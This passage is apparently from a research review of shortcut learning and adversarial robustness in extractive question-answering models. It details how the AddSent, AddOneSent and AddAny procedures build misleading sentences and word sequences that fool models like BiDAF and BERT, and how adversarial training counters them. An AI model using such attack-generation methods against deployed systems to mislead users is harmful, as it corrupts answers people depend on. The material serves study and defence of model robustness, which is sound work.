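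BiDAF's F1 on SQuAD was 77.2 with full questions, 44.6 with only the first four words, 25.0 with the first two and 14.9 with the first one. For a question about when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, BiDAF could answer "November 2014" from the word "When" alone, because the passage contains no other date. For 76.3% of SQuAD questions, the answer was in the passage sentence most similar to the question. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest.

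Sugawara and colleagues called a question hard if the system scored zero when given only the question's first two words and the answer was outside the passage sentence most similar to the question. The table shows the results for seven of the datasets. Scores are F1 for the first four, Rouge-L (a measure of shared wording) for NarrativeQA, and accuracy for RACE and MCTest, where random guessing gets 25%.

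| Dataset | Full question | First two words | Answer in most similar sentence | Share of hard questions | Score on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 25.0 | 76.3% | 15.7% | 45.2 |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 30.3 | 46.3% | 30.0% | 40.9 |
| TriviaQA | 49.3 | 18.5 | 20.5% | 59.8% | 32.5 |
| QAngaroo | 49.3 | 48.0 | 4.2% | 36.9% | 2.6 |
| NarrativeQA | 43.7 | 13.0 | 52.6% | 28.2% | 39.6 |
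| RACE | 42.7 | 37.7 | 23.2% | 58.8% | 23.5 |
| MCTest | 34.3 | 33.9 | 33.5% | 62.4% | 4.3 |

SQuAD had a smaller share of hard questions than any other dataset in the table. The scores in the last column are less informative than they look, because the definition of "hard" excludes every question that the same system got right from its first two words, which guarantees some of the drop. The 4.3% score on MCTest is far below random guessing, which makes sense only if the selection removed most of the lucky guesses. QAngaroo is another extreme case because its questions are short database entries such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", so the first two words give the system nearly everything it uses.

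Hand annotation gives more independent evidence. Sugawara and colleagues annotated 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset without knowing which were which. They then set aside flawed questions and those with only one candidate answer. Among the remaining SQuAD questions, word matching was enough to answer 13 of 22 easy ones but only 5 of 23 hard ones. Background knowledge was necessary for 5 of the easy questions and 11 of the hard ones. Easy and hard questions required several sentences about equally often.

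These results come from recurrent models. Ho and colleagues note that Sen and Saffari (2020) extended the test to BERT, which could also answer questions with most of their words removed.

### Questions cut to a word or two

The first words of a question may not be the ones a model relies on. In work that preceded their code-word example, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, searched for the fewest words that would keep a model's answer the same. Suppose the model gives answer y to question x with probability f(y | x). The importance of the word xᵢ is how far that probability falls without it:

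importance(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" shortens SQuAD questions while leaving the passage intact. It removes the least important word from the question, recalculates the importance of the remaining words, and repeats this for as long as the model chooses exactly the same span. It also tries several orders of removal to find the shortest version it can.

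"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" (Feng et al., 2018) reduced SQuAD questions to an average of 2.27 words without changing the answers of DrQA's reader, a recurrent model. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On a sample of 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, human F1 fell from 80.6 with the full questions to 31.7 with the reduced ones.

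In another example, the passage gives the practice locations of both the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question is where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl. Removing "Broncos" from the question affected the model's prediction less than removing any other word. The model kept its answer with about 90% confidence, even though the question no longer identified the team.

Feng and colleagues' reduced questions show that a model can disregard words that are essential to a person and remain just as confident. They do not show that two words are usually enough to answer a SQuAD question. Feng and colleagues searched for the best words in each question separately and accepted only cuts that preserved the model's answer, so its score had to stay the same. When Sugawara and colleagues kept only the first two words of each question, BiDAF's F1 fell to 25.0.

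Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence, since nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to be unsure when a question makes no sense. As a remedy, they trained the model further to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct answers to ordinary questions. The second rewards high entropy H on the reduced questions x̃, meaning that the model spreads its probability over many answers. λ sets the balance between the two. After this training, the shortest questions that kept the model's answer averaged 4.97 words, and human F1 on them was 51.6. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?" Accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 77.4 to 78.0. Training on questions with randomly deleted words did not have the same effect.

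Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, estimated how much each question word contributed to a model's answer. One model that answers questions about images kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions. But it kept 44% of its accuracy with no question at all, so most of the remaining accuracy came from the image. A model that answers questions about tables needed a vocabulary of five words to keep half of its accuracy.

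"Did the Model Understand the Question?" uses word importance to explain when a misleading sentence added to a SQuAD passage changes a model's answer, though it does not repeat its deletion test on SQuAD. Among 1,000 such sentences, those that kept all the question's nouns and adjectives that were important to the model succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 37% for those that lacked at least one. This suggests that the model did rely on particular question words, even if a person would have chosen different ones.

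### Answers that are always in the first sentence

A model can also learn where in a passage the answers tend to be. Extractive models are prone to this because they answer by predicting the positions of a span's first and last words. To test this, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BiDAF, BERT and XLNet (another encoder model) on only the 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions whose answers are in the passage's first sentence. They tested these models on the full development set and compared them with the same models trained on an equal number of randomly chosen questions.

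| Training questions | BiDAF F1 | BERT F1 | XLNet F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| 28,263 random questions | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| 28,263 questions with first-sentence answers | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| The same, with passages cut to the first sentence | 63.2 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| The same, with sentences in random order | 65.2 | 81.9 | 86.2 |

BERT still scored 85.8 on test questions with answers in the first sentence, but only 12.1 on the others. The last two rows of the table show that position was the main cause. They use the same questions and answers as the third row, but the rule "choose from the first sentence" no longer helps, because it excludes nothing when the passage is one sentence long and is often wrong when the sentences are in random order.

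Ko and colleagues wanted a model to learn from the skewed data without learning the skew. Their solution adds a second set of scores during training, based only on how often answers occur in each position. If pᵢ is the model's probability for position i and bᵢ is the probability from position alone, training uses

p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g · log bᵢ)

The model also learns the weight g, separately for each example. Because the position scores already favour the first sentence, the model gains little by learning to favour it too, and has to learn what distinguishes the answer from other words there. At test time, the model uses p alone, without the position scores.

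With this method, BERT's F1 rose from 37.5 to 81.6, close to the 85.1 from random questions. Learning the weight g was crucial, since fixing it at 1 gave only 42.2. A weight of 1 probably makes the bias too weak. Ko and colleagues set log b to 1 for the first sentence and 0 elsewhere, so with g at 1, a word in the first sentence is only about 2.7 times as likely as an otherwise equal word elsewhere. The learned weight averaged 7.42, which makes it roughly 1,700 times as likely. That fits much better with a training set where every answer is in the first sentence.

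The experiment shows that these models readily learn to use answer position when it is a perfect cue, but it is weak evidence that models trained on all of SQuAD rely on it. BERT trained on the full set scored 88.7 on questions answered in the first sentence and 88.6 on the rest. There was almost no position bias to correct, and overall F1 was nearly unchanged at 88.4 with the learned-weight method.

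### Why training finds the cues first

In ordinary SQuAD, a question that allows a shortcut may differ from one that doesn't in topic, length and much else. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021), Lai, Zhang and colleagues therefore made two versions of each question, one with a shortcut and one without. They produced paraphrases by machine-translating English into German, then Chinese, then back to English.

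Their first dataset tests answer type. They paraphrased each question so that it shared few words with the answer sentence. The challenging version keeps the whole passage, including other entities of the right type, while the shortcut version leaves out the sentences that contain those entities. For "When did Luther graduate?", the challenging passage includes both the year he entered university, 1501, and the year he received his master's degree, 1506. The shortcut passage has only the second date, so "when" is enough to find it.

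In the second dataset, which tests word matching, the answer sentence is paraphrased instead of the question. The challenging passage contains only the paraphrase, while the shortcut passage also contains the original sentence, which shares most of its words with the question.

Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF and BERT on different mixtures of the shortcut and challenging versions of the questions. On the first dataset, BiDAF's F1 on challenging test questions was 69% when all the training questions were challenging, and 55% when 90% of them had shortcuts. BERT also did worse on challenging questions as the share of shortcut questions in training grew, and so did both models on the second dataset. BiDAF could therefore have learned more about paraphrase than it did when most of its training questions had shortcuts.

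The shortcuts were also easier to learn. Lai and colleagues trained BERT separately on answer-type questions with shortcuts and on those without. It reached an F1 of 90% on its training data after 250 steps with shortcuts and 350 without. When they limited how many units of its final layer BERT could use to choose an answer, it needed 96 to reach 91% with shortcuts and 384 without.

In mixed training, scores on shortcut questions rose rapidly in the first few hundred steps, well ahead of scores on challenging questions. Lai and colleagues suggest that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its current error, finds the easy solution first. If that solution answers 90% of the training questions, the rest contribute too little error to push the model toward a better method. When only 10% of the questions have shortcuts, most of the error remains and training keeps reducing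 it. In that case, BiDAF's F1 gap between the two versions of the answer-type questions peaked at 27 points and then fell to 24.

The fall was small, and some gap remained even when every training question was challenging. Lai and colleagues suspected that the models were guessing among the entities of the right type, which always works if there is only one. To prevent this, they made a copy of the first dataset and replaced its entities with random people, places and times, so the answer to a "who" question might be "America". After training on challenging questions alone, both models did about equally well on the two versions. The gap returned as the share of shortcut questions in training increased.

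## Appending a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages

A model can answer so many SQuAD questions by picking a span of the right type from a sentence that shares words with the question that an ordinary score can't show whether it has learned much else. Jia and Liang's distractors test for this because each one contains a wrong answer of the right type, along with many of the question's words.

### Adversarial accuracy

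Jia and Liang define an adversary as a procedure A that takes a passage p, a question q and an answer a, and returns an altered example (p′, q′, a′). Some adversaries also consult the model f under test. The model's adversarial accuracy is its average F1 over the n altered examples:

Adv(f) = (1/n) Σ F1(f(p′, q′), a′), where (p′, q′, a′) = A(p, q, a, f)

This is the ordinary SQuAD score, computed on altered examples. Without limits on A, the score would be meaningless, because an adversary could replace every question with nonsense. Jia and Liang therefore require each altered example to be valid, meaning that a person would give a′ as the answer, and close to the original. They don't define closeness precisely, but their adversaries only add text at the end of the passage.

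"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" describes the choice to add the misleading sentence at the end of the passage as somewhat arbitrary. A sentence added at the start would displace the topic sentence, and one added in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

### Overstability

The idea came from computer vision, where researchers had found that noise too faint for people to notice can change an image classifier's answer. In one example from Jia and Liang's conference talk, a classifier was 58% confident that a picture showed a panda. With the noise added, it was 99% confident that the picture showed a gibbon. This weakness is oversensitivity, in which the model treats two inputs as different when they mean the same thing.

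The equivalent for text would be to paraphrase the passage, but most small edits to a sentence change its meaning. Jia and Liang took advantage of this. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" have almost the same words, but the second is not about Tesla. A model that treats them as equivalent has the opposite weakness, overstability, which is the failure to detect that a small edit has changed the meaning.

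The term "overstability" can be confusing, because a model misled by an added sentence does change its answer. The term refers to the model's judgment of whether a sentence answers the question, which stays the same even when a changed name or date should reverse it.

A model can struggle with both paraphrased questions and misleading passages, but to different degrees. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading comprehension dataset, tests the two separately. Its baseline models lost some accuracy when questions were paraphrased and considerably more when the passage contained misleading text.

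### AddSent and AddOneSent

Jia and Liang's main adversary, AddSent, generates its distractors in four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. **Change the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It replaces names and numbers with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors that places words with similar uses close together. The question becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
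2. **Invent an answer.** The program sorts the correct answer into one of 26 types, each with a fake answer that Jia and Liang chose by hand. Here, the correct answer is a proper noun that the software does not recognize as a person, place or other familiar kind of name. The fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. **Make a statement.** About 50 handwritten grammar rules combine the changed question with the fake answer. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
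4. **Correct the statement.** Five crowdworkers edit the sentence independently. Three others then discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent tries each of the remaining sentences (up to five) on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If there is nothing to change in the first step, or the crowdworkers reject every version, AddSent leaves the passage unchanged.

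AddOneSent picks at random from the same sentences as AddSent. It needs no access to the model, so every model gets the same altered passages. AddSent needs only the model's answers to a few versions of each passage.

### Searching for words that mislead

AddAny drops the requirement that the added text make sense. It starts with ten random words from a list of the 1,000 most common words in a collection of English texts, and then improves them one at a time. For each position, the program tries twenty more random common words and every word in the question. It keeps the word that minimizes the model's expected F1:

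expected F1 = Σ P(b | p + s, q) · F1(b, a)

The sum covers every answer b the model might give, P is the model's probability for that answer, and s is the added text. The expected score shows whether a new word has brought the model closer to a mistake, while the F1 of the model's top answer stays the same until the model switches to a different answer.

The program makes up to six passes through the ten positions and stops as soon as the model's top answer has an F1 of zero. If it has not stopped after three passes, it adds four random starting sequences.

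Jia and Liang show part of a search for the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", whose correct answer is Prague. The starting words included "heavy industry art countries". The program changed "theory" to "city", then "applied" to "what", and eventually reached "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move". The ensemble version of BiDAF then answered "medical".

Such a search can take thousands of queries for one question, and it requires access to the model's probabilities as well as its answer. This is still less access than many attacks on image classifiers need, because those attacks use gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the output.

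Repeating the question's words is an obvious way to mislead a model that relies on lexical overlap. To see whether other words would work, Jia and Liang built AddCommon, which runs the same search using only the common words. Some overlap remains because common words also occur in questions. For the Tesla question, the search produced "finally back would move york hotel through then immediately later", which shares "move" with the question, and BiDAF answered "york hotel".

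### The scores

Jia and Liang ran the experiments on 1,000 random questions from the SQuAD development set. They developed the adversaries on two recurrent models, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, each as a single model and as an ensemble. The table gives F1 scores.

| Adversary | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
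| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 43.4 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Jia and Liang then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve published models that they hadn't used during development. Across these and the four they had used, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to 46.6 under AddOneSent.

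These averages probably understate the effect of a distractor, because they include questions for which AddSent produced no usable sentence. *Adversarial Examples for SQuAD*, the copy of the data on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, has 1,787 items for AddOneSent, including unaltered ones. If each of the 1,000 questions appears once in its original form, 787 also have an altered version. Assuming the other 213 were of average difficulty, F1 on the altered questions was about 39 under AddOneSent and 26 under AddSent.

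A high score on the original passages did not ensure a high score under AddSent. The ReasoNet ensemble had the highest original score, 81.1, but scored 39.4 under AddSent. DCR scored more than ten points below the BiDAF ensemble on the original passages but beat it under AddSent, 37.8 to 34.2. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader scored highest under AddSent, at 46.2 and 46.6. Jia and Liang suspect that a layer relating distant parts of the passage helped these models gather more support for the correct answer, but they did not test this.

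*The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) found that test sets made by rules contain many similar examples, which a model tends to get right or wrong together, so its score can vary from one training run to the next. This variation could change the ranking of two similar models, but it is a poor explanation for the large drops in all sixteen models.

### How well people did

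To check that people could still find the answers, Jia and Liang showed each original and altered passage to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer, or a random one of the three if they all disagreed. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent.

At first sight, the AddSent result suggests that the sentences misled people too. But AddSent scores a question by the worst answer to any of its versions, which turns occasional carelessness into a much larger loss. Suppose that a group of three makes an unrelated mistake on 5% of passages. If five groups each see one version of the same question, the chance that at least one group makes such a mistake is

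1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

This would happen even if all five groups saw the original passage. A model with fixed settings gives the same answer to the same input every time, so repetition alone would not lower its score.

AddOneSent is a fairer comparison because each question has one version, chosen without looking at anyone's answer. People lost 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen models lost an average of 28.8. When people answered correctly on the original passage but incorrectly on AddSent, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence, so most of these errors were probably ordinary mistakes.

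### Where the wrong answers came from

Jia and Liang analyzed errors on questions that a model had answered exactly right before the change. When AddSent made one of their four main models fail, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. If the extra length alone had confused the models, more of the wrong answers should have come from the original passage.

The single version of BiDAF gave an answer of more than 29 words in 5.0% of its failures, longer than any reference answer in the development set. BiDAF predicts the start and end of its answer independently, so it can place the start in the original text and the end in the added sentence.

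In a sample of 100 distractors that fooled the BiDAF ensemble, 75 had a name changed from the question, 33 had an antonym and 17 had a changed number or date, with some containing more than one kind of change. A few barely offered an answer. For example, the distractor "Tanzania is curbing corruption" led the model to answer "corruption" when asked how Kenya curbs corruption.

Models were more likely to withstand the distractor when the question shared an exact phrase with the original passage or was short. Among questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. Similarly, 32.7% of the questions it still got right had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. AddSent always changes at least one of the question's words when it creates the distractor. In a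 long question, many other words still match the distractor, but in a short one the change can make the distractor look irrelevant.

Both patterns would be expected if models chose between the original sentence and the distractor mainly by lexical overlap with the question. But these are correlations, and short questions or questions that copy the passage may also be easier for a careful reader.

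Mudrakarta and colleagues provided more direct evidence by editing distractors that had failed. The sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool their model when the question asked who was Count of Melfi. Their measure of word importance showed that the model relied heavily on "Melfi". When they put that word back in place of "Bracco", the model gave the wrong answer, even though the new sentence still doesn't identify the Count of Melfi.

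They also found that distractors worked when they changed a word the model gave little weight to. The model largely ignored "Super" in a question about Super Bowl XXIV, so a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" could mislead it. Distractors could also work by including a question word that was missing from the passage. The passage about the Panthers did not contain the word "hotel", and a sentence placing the Vikings at "Chicago hotel" led the model to a wrong answer.

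### Examples that fool more than one model

Jia and Liang also tested whether text chosen to fool one of the four models would fool the others. The averages below come from their results for each pair of models.

| Adversary | Average F1 of the targeted model | Average F1 of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.1 |
| AddAny | 6.7 | 51.0 |

The sentences AddSent selected worked nearly as well on models that were not used to select them. They were also harder than AddOneSent's randomly selected sentences, on which the same four models averaged 43.4. The same sentences therefore tended to mislead different models, which suggests a shared weakness.

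AddAny was much more specific to its target. Word sequences chosen for the single Match-LSTM reduced its F1 to 7.6, but the BiDAF ensemble still scored 60.9 on them. The sequences transferred best within one architecture, where those chosen for the BiDAF ensemble reduced the single BiDAF's F1 to 25.0. Most of AddAny's effect thus came from exploiting the peculiarities of a particular model.

### How far the evidence goes

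The distractors almost never contradicted the correct answer. Jia and Liang checked 100 AddSent examples that had made the BiDAF ensemble answer incorrectly and found one contradiction and seven minor grammatical errors. The contradiction arose because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which barely changed the meaning. They also checked 100 AddAny failures and found no contradictions, as expected, because AddAny's distractors are gibberish.

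Choosing the most harmful text for each model is a bigger problem for interpreting the scores. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that if a model makes any errors at all, it should be possible to assemble a test on which it scores zero. He was writing about questions people write to defeat a model, but the argument also applies to AddAny. Its average of 6.7 shows that a search can find a failure for almost any question, but it is weak evidence of how often a model would fail on text not chosen to make it fail. AddSent has a milder version of this problem. AddOneSent avoids it, so the drop from 75.4 to 46.6 is the best single measure of the weakness, even though it is smaller than the more widely quoted drop to 36.

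Jia and Liang have evidence that the models did not favour the last sentence of the passage, where AddSent puts the distractor. An ordinary BiDAF model scored 34.8 on AddSent, and 34.3 on a version that put the distractor at the beginning and used different fake answers.

A stronger objection is that the added sentences can sound artificial. An encyclopedia article on Super Bowl 50 would not normally end with "The Champ Bowl was played on August 18th,1991", a distractor in the Hugging Face copy. People can recognize this sentence as out of place and discount it, so its oddness, as well as careful reading, may contribute to their high scores. SQuAD's training passages gave the models no reason to learn to do the same. A less conspicuous distractor might have misled more people, narrowing the gap between people and models.

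Unfamiliar text can also change a model's answer without supplying a plausible wrong one. In one AddCommon example from Jia and Liang's talk, the question is which act sets the standard of sanity for members of the Scottish Parliament. The program added ten unrelated words, beginning "english our programs industry", and the BiDAF ensemble switched from the correct act to the British Nationality Act 1981, which the original passage also mentions. Overstability doesn't explain this error well, since the added words don't resemble an answer to the question. It is still the better explanation for AddSent, because nearly all the wrong answers there came from the distractor.

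The models still answered many questions about the altered passages correctly, so the result doesn't prove that they understood nothing. A model can fail to check a name or date in one sentence and still use grammar or word meaning properly in another. The result shows only that models from 2017 and earlier were unreliable at telling an answer from a near match. Bowman criticizes later papers for citing it as if it described current systems, when newer models had already made substantial progress on the same test.

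Jia (2020), in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, traces part of the weakness to the design of SQuAD. Every question has an answer in its passage, so a model only has to pick the span that seems most related to the question, without checking whether the passage supports that answer. Picking a span is much easier than checking it when only a few spans are plausible.

If that is the cause, the training data may be more at fault than the models. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) distinguish a model that has not seen the examples it needs from one that cannot learn from them. Jia and Liang's main scores could reflect either problem, because the models they tested had trained only on ordinary SQuAD passages.

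## Training models on misleading sentences

If distractors mislead models because ordinary SQuAD passages contain so few of them, an obvious remedy is to add distractors to the training data. Jia and Liang tried this with BiDAF. Paying crowdworkers to correct a sentence for every training question would have been too expensive, so Jia and Liang used the raw output of AddSent's rules, which can be ungrammatical. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original questions plus copies whose passages ended with a raw distractor, and another on the original questions alone. The table gives F1 scores.

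| Test passages | Trained on original questions | Trained with distractors added |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

AddSentMod is a variant of AddSent that puts the distractor at the start of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. Neither change should matter to a model that checks whether a sentence answers the question, but the extra training raised F1 by 35.6 points on AddSent and only 4.9 on AddSentMod. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject AddSent's usual fake answers. Both rules are new shortcuts that a model can follow without comparing the distractor with the question.

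"Robust to distractors" can mean at least three things. A model may resist only the distractors it trained on. It may also resist new distractors of the same kind, with different fake answers or in different positions. Or it may resist a kind of misleading text it never saw in training. The third matters most for reading, but BiDAF's score of 70.4 is evidence only of the first.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, fine-tuned ELECTRA-base, an encoder model, on 80% ordinary SQuAD questions and 20% AddSent questions. Exact match on AddSent rose from 68.9 to 88.4, but they tested on no other adversarial set. They also don't explain how they kept the training and test questions apart. They used 10,570 ordinary training examples, which is the size of the SQuAD development set from which AddSent was made, so the model may have trained on some of its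 test questions. Their error analysis, of the much smaller ELECTRA-small before any training on distractors, is inconsistent. One table implies that this model got 54% of AddSent right, and another implies 41%.

### Varying the position and the fake answer

AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers, so Jia and Liang's result doesn't show which of the two BiDAF had learned. Wang and Bansal (2018) separated them in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. They used a stronger version of BiDAF and put distractors in 20% of its training examples. They trained one model on ordinary AddSent distractors and another on AddSentDiverse, which inserts the distractor at a random place in the passage and takes the fake answer from another SQuAD question with the same type of answer. The scores are again F1.

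| Test passages | Original training | AddSent training | AddSentDiverse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| AddSent (distractor last) | 42.5 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Distractor first | 41.5 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
| Distractor at a random place | 40.5 | 59.0 | 76.0 |
| AddSentMod (first, with new fake answers) | 42.0 | 46.9 | 77.1 |

After AddSent training, moving the distractor to the front of the paragraph lowered F1 by 27.6 points, and also changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. The model had therefore mainly learned the distractor's position. When the distractor was placed at random, 77% of the model's errors were still spans taken from it.

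A model trained with distractors only at the front had the opposite weakness, scoring 79.8 when the distractor came first and 60.2 when it came last. Wang and Bansal could also predict less obvious cases by counting how often each position, measured from either end of the passage, held a distractor in training. For example, always inserting the distractor as the sixth sentence should teach a model to discount the end of a passage, because many SQuAD passages have only about five sentences. The model trained this way scored 77.7 with the distractor last and 64.4 with it first. Placing distractors at random removes nearly all of this information about position.

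AddSentDiverse closed the loopholes, but the model trained on it scored 2.6 points lower on AddSent than one trained on AddSent alone. The model still had trouble with antonyms, which AddSent uses to change the question. Word vectors don't distinguish antonyms well because opposites occur in similar contexts. Wang and Bansal therefore marked each word in the question or passage that had a synonym or antonym in the other. This raised the AddSent score from 77.0 to 78.9 and brought the score on ordinary SQuAD to 84.5, nearly its original level. The same markers added only 2 points to the AddSent score of a model trained without distractors, because little in its training required it to learn how an antonym affects the answer.

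Of the errors that remained on AddSent, 64% were on questions the model also got wrong without a distractor, and 33% were answers taken from the distractor. That is a large improvement, but all the adversarial tests used AddSent's rules for changing the question and turning it into a statement. Wang and Bansal showed that a model can learn to resist new distractors of the same kind. They hoped the method would carry over to other kinds of inserted text, but did not test this.

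### Questions without an answer

AddSent adds a sentence to the passage that nearly matches the question. With an unanswerable question, the passage is unchanged and the question nearly matches something already in it. In both cases, the model has to notice a difference that changes the meaning.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original dataset. For each paragraph, crowdworkers wrote up to five questions that it could not answer. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asked for. The workers also saw the original SQuAD questions, so that theirs would look similar. These rules were meant to keep models from identifying unanswerable questions by word overlap or answer type.

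In one example, a paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act and a separate 1937 treaty on whaling. The question asks for the treaty's name, which the paragraph doesn't give. Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of the new questions by what made them unanswerable.

| Type | What the passage says | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Hospital pharmacies outsource high-risk preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" | 9% |
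| Antonym | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforest spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" | 20% |
| Changed name, number or date | The Third Assessment Report projected a sea level rise | Asks about the fourth report | 21% |
| Mutually exclusive condition | BSkyB waived a charge for some subscribers | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" | 15% |
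| Impossible condition | Union forces left Jacksonville but later returned | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" | 4% |
| Other missing information | Researchers identified the cause of the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" | 24% |
| Answerable after all | | | 7% |

AddSent's edits cover only antonyms and changed names, numbers and dates, which account for 41% of the sample. Unanswerable questions made by such rules were also considerably easier than those in SQuAD 2.0. The best model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had an F1 of 89.6 when they trained and tested it with the rule-made questions, but 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. On the hidden test set it scored 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people. A program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9, because about half of the test questions are unanswerable and declining counts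 as correct on those.

In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested whether this training also helps with distractors. They fine-tuned three encoder models on the original SQuAD (version 1.1) or on SQuAD 2.0, then added sentences much like those of AddOneSent to the passages of answerable questions. Each cell in the table gives F1 before and after the addition.

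| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, not allowed to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 58.9 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

Training on SQuAD 2.0 changed how the models failed, though at first it seems to have made them worse. The distractor made RoBERTa switch from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of questions after SQuAD 1.1 training, and on only 8.0% after SQuAD 2.0 training. On another 20.5%, the SQuAD 2.0 model switched from a right answer to "unanswerable", apparently rejecting the distractor without selecting the sentence that answered the question.

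Tran and colleagues interpret this as hidden robustness, which they revealed by making the models choose an answer. Some of it may instead come from a shortcut learned in training. In SQuAD 2.0, a near match between question and passage often means that the question has no answer, so a model could learn to decline whenever it finds a near match, even if the answer is elsewhere in the passage. Forcing an answer also requires knowing beforehand that the question has one, which defeats the purpose of teaching a model to decline.

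Still, the forced models scored 4.6 to 7.2 points higher on the altered passages than those trained on SQuAD 1.1, and about the same on the original passages. None of them had trained on passages with added sentences. This is some evidence of transfer to a new kind of misleading text, but the distractors lowered their scores by 15.5 to 18.9 points.

### Questions that should change the answer

SQuAD 2.0 did not stop models from ignoring important words in a question. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, started with questions that BERT had answered and searched for altered versions to which it gave the same answer with more confidence. If x is the original question and passage, x′ the altered version and y the model's answer, the search succeeds when

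P(y | x′) > P(y | x)

A reading comprehension model is undersensitive when it keeps its answer even though the question has changed in meaning. For example, one passage says that the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo" after attacking it. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed, BERT gave the correct answer with 98% probability. When asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed after the Spanish attack, it gave the same answer with 99% probability. Undersensitivity is close to what Jia and Liang call overstability, except that they change the passage instead of the question.

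The search replaces either a name with another of the same type or a word with another of the same part of speech, such as "patronized" with "betrayed". Replacing words produced a successful change for more than 60% of questions with a small search and for 95% with a larger one. But some altered questions made no sense, and others still had the original answer. When Welbl and colleagues inspected a sample of successes, only 51% of the word changes were valid, compared with 84% of the name changes. The larger word search therefore probably found a real failure on about half of the questions.

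Training on SQuAD 2.0 helped. The smallest search for name changes succeeded 34% of the time against a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 and 70% of the time against one trained on SQuAD 1.1. The comparison is imperfect because a SQuAD 1.1 model cannot decline to answer.

Welbl and colleagues then trained models on altered questions, either by adding them to the training data or by searching for harmful ones during training. Both methods made the models less vulnerable on new questions and to replacement words not used in training, without lowering ordinary test scores. The models also improved on AddSent and AddOneSent, which alter passages rather than questions, so this is better evidence of transfer than a gain from training on AddSent itself. However, the two tasks are still closely related, because both depend on noticing a changed name or word.

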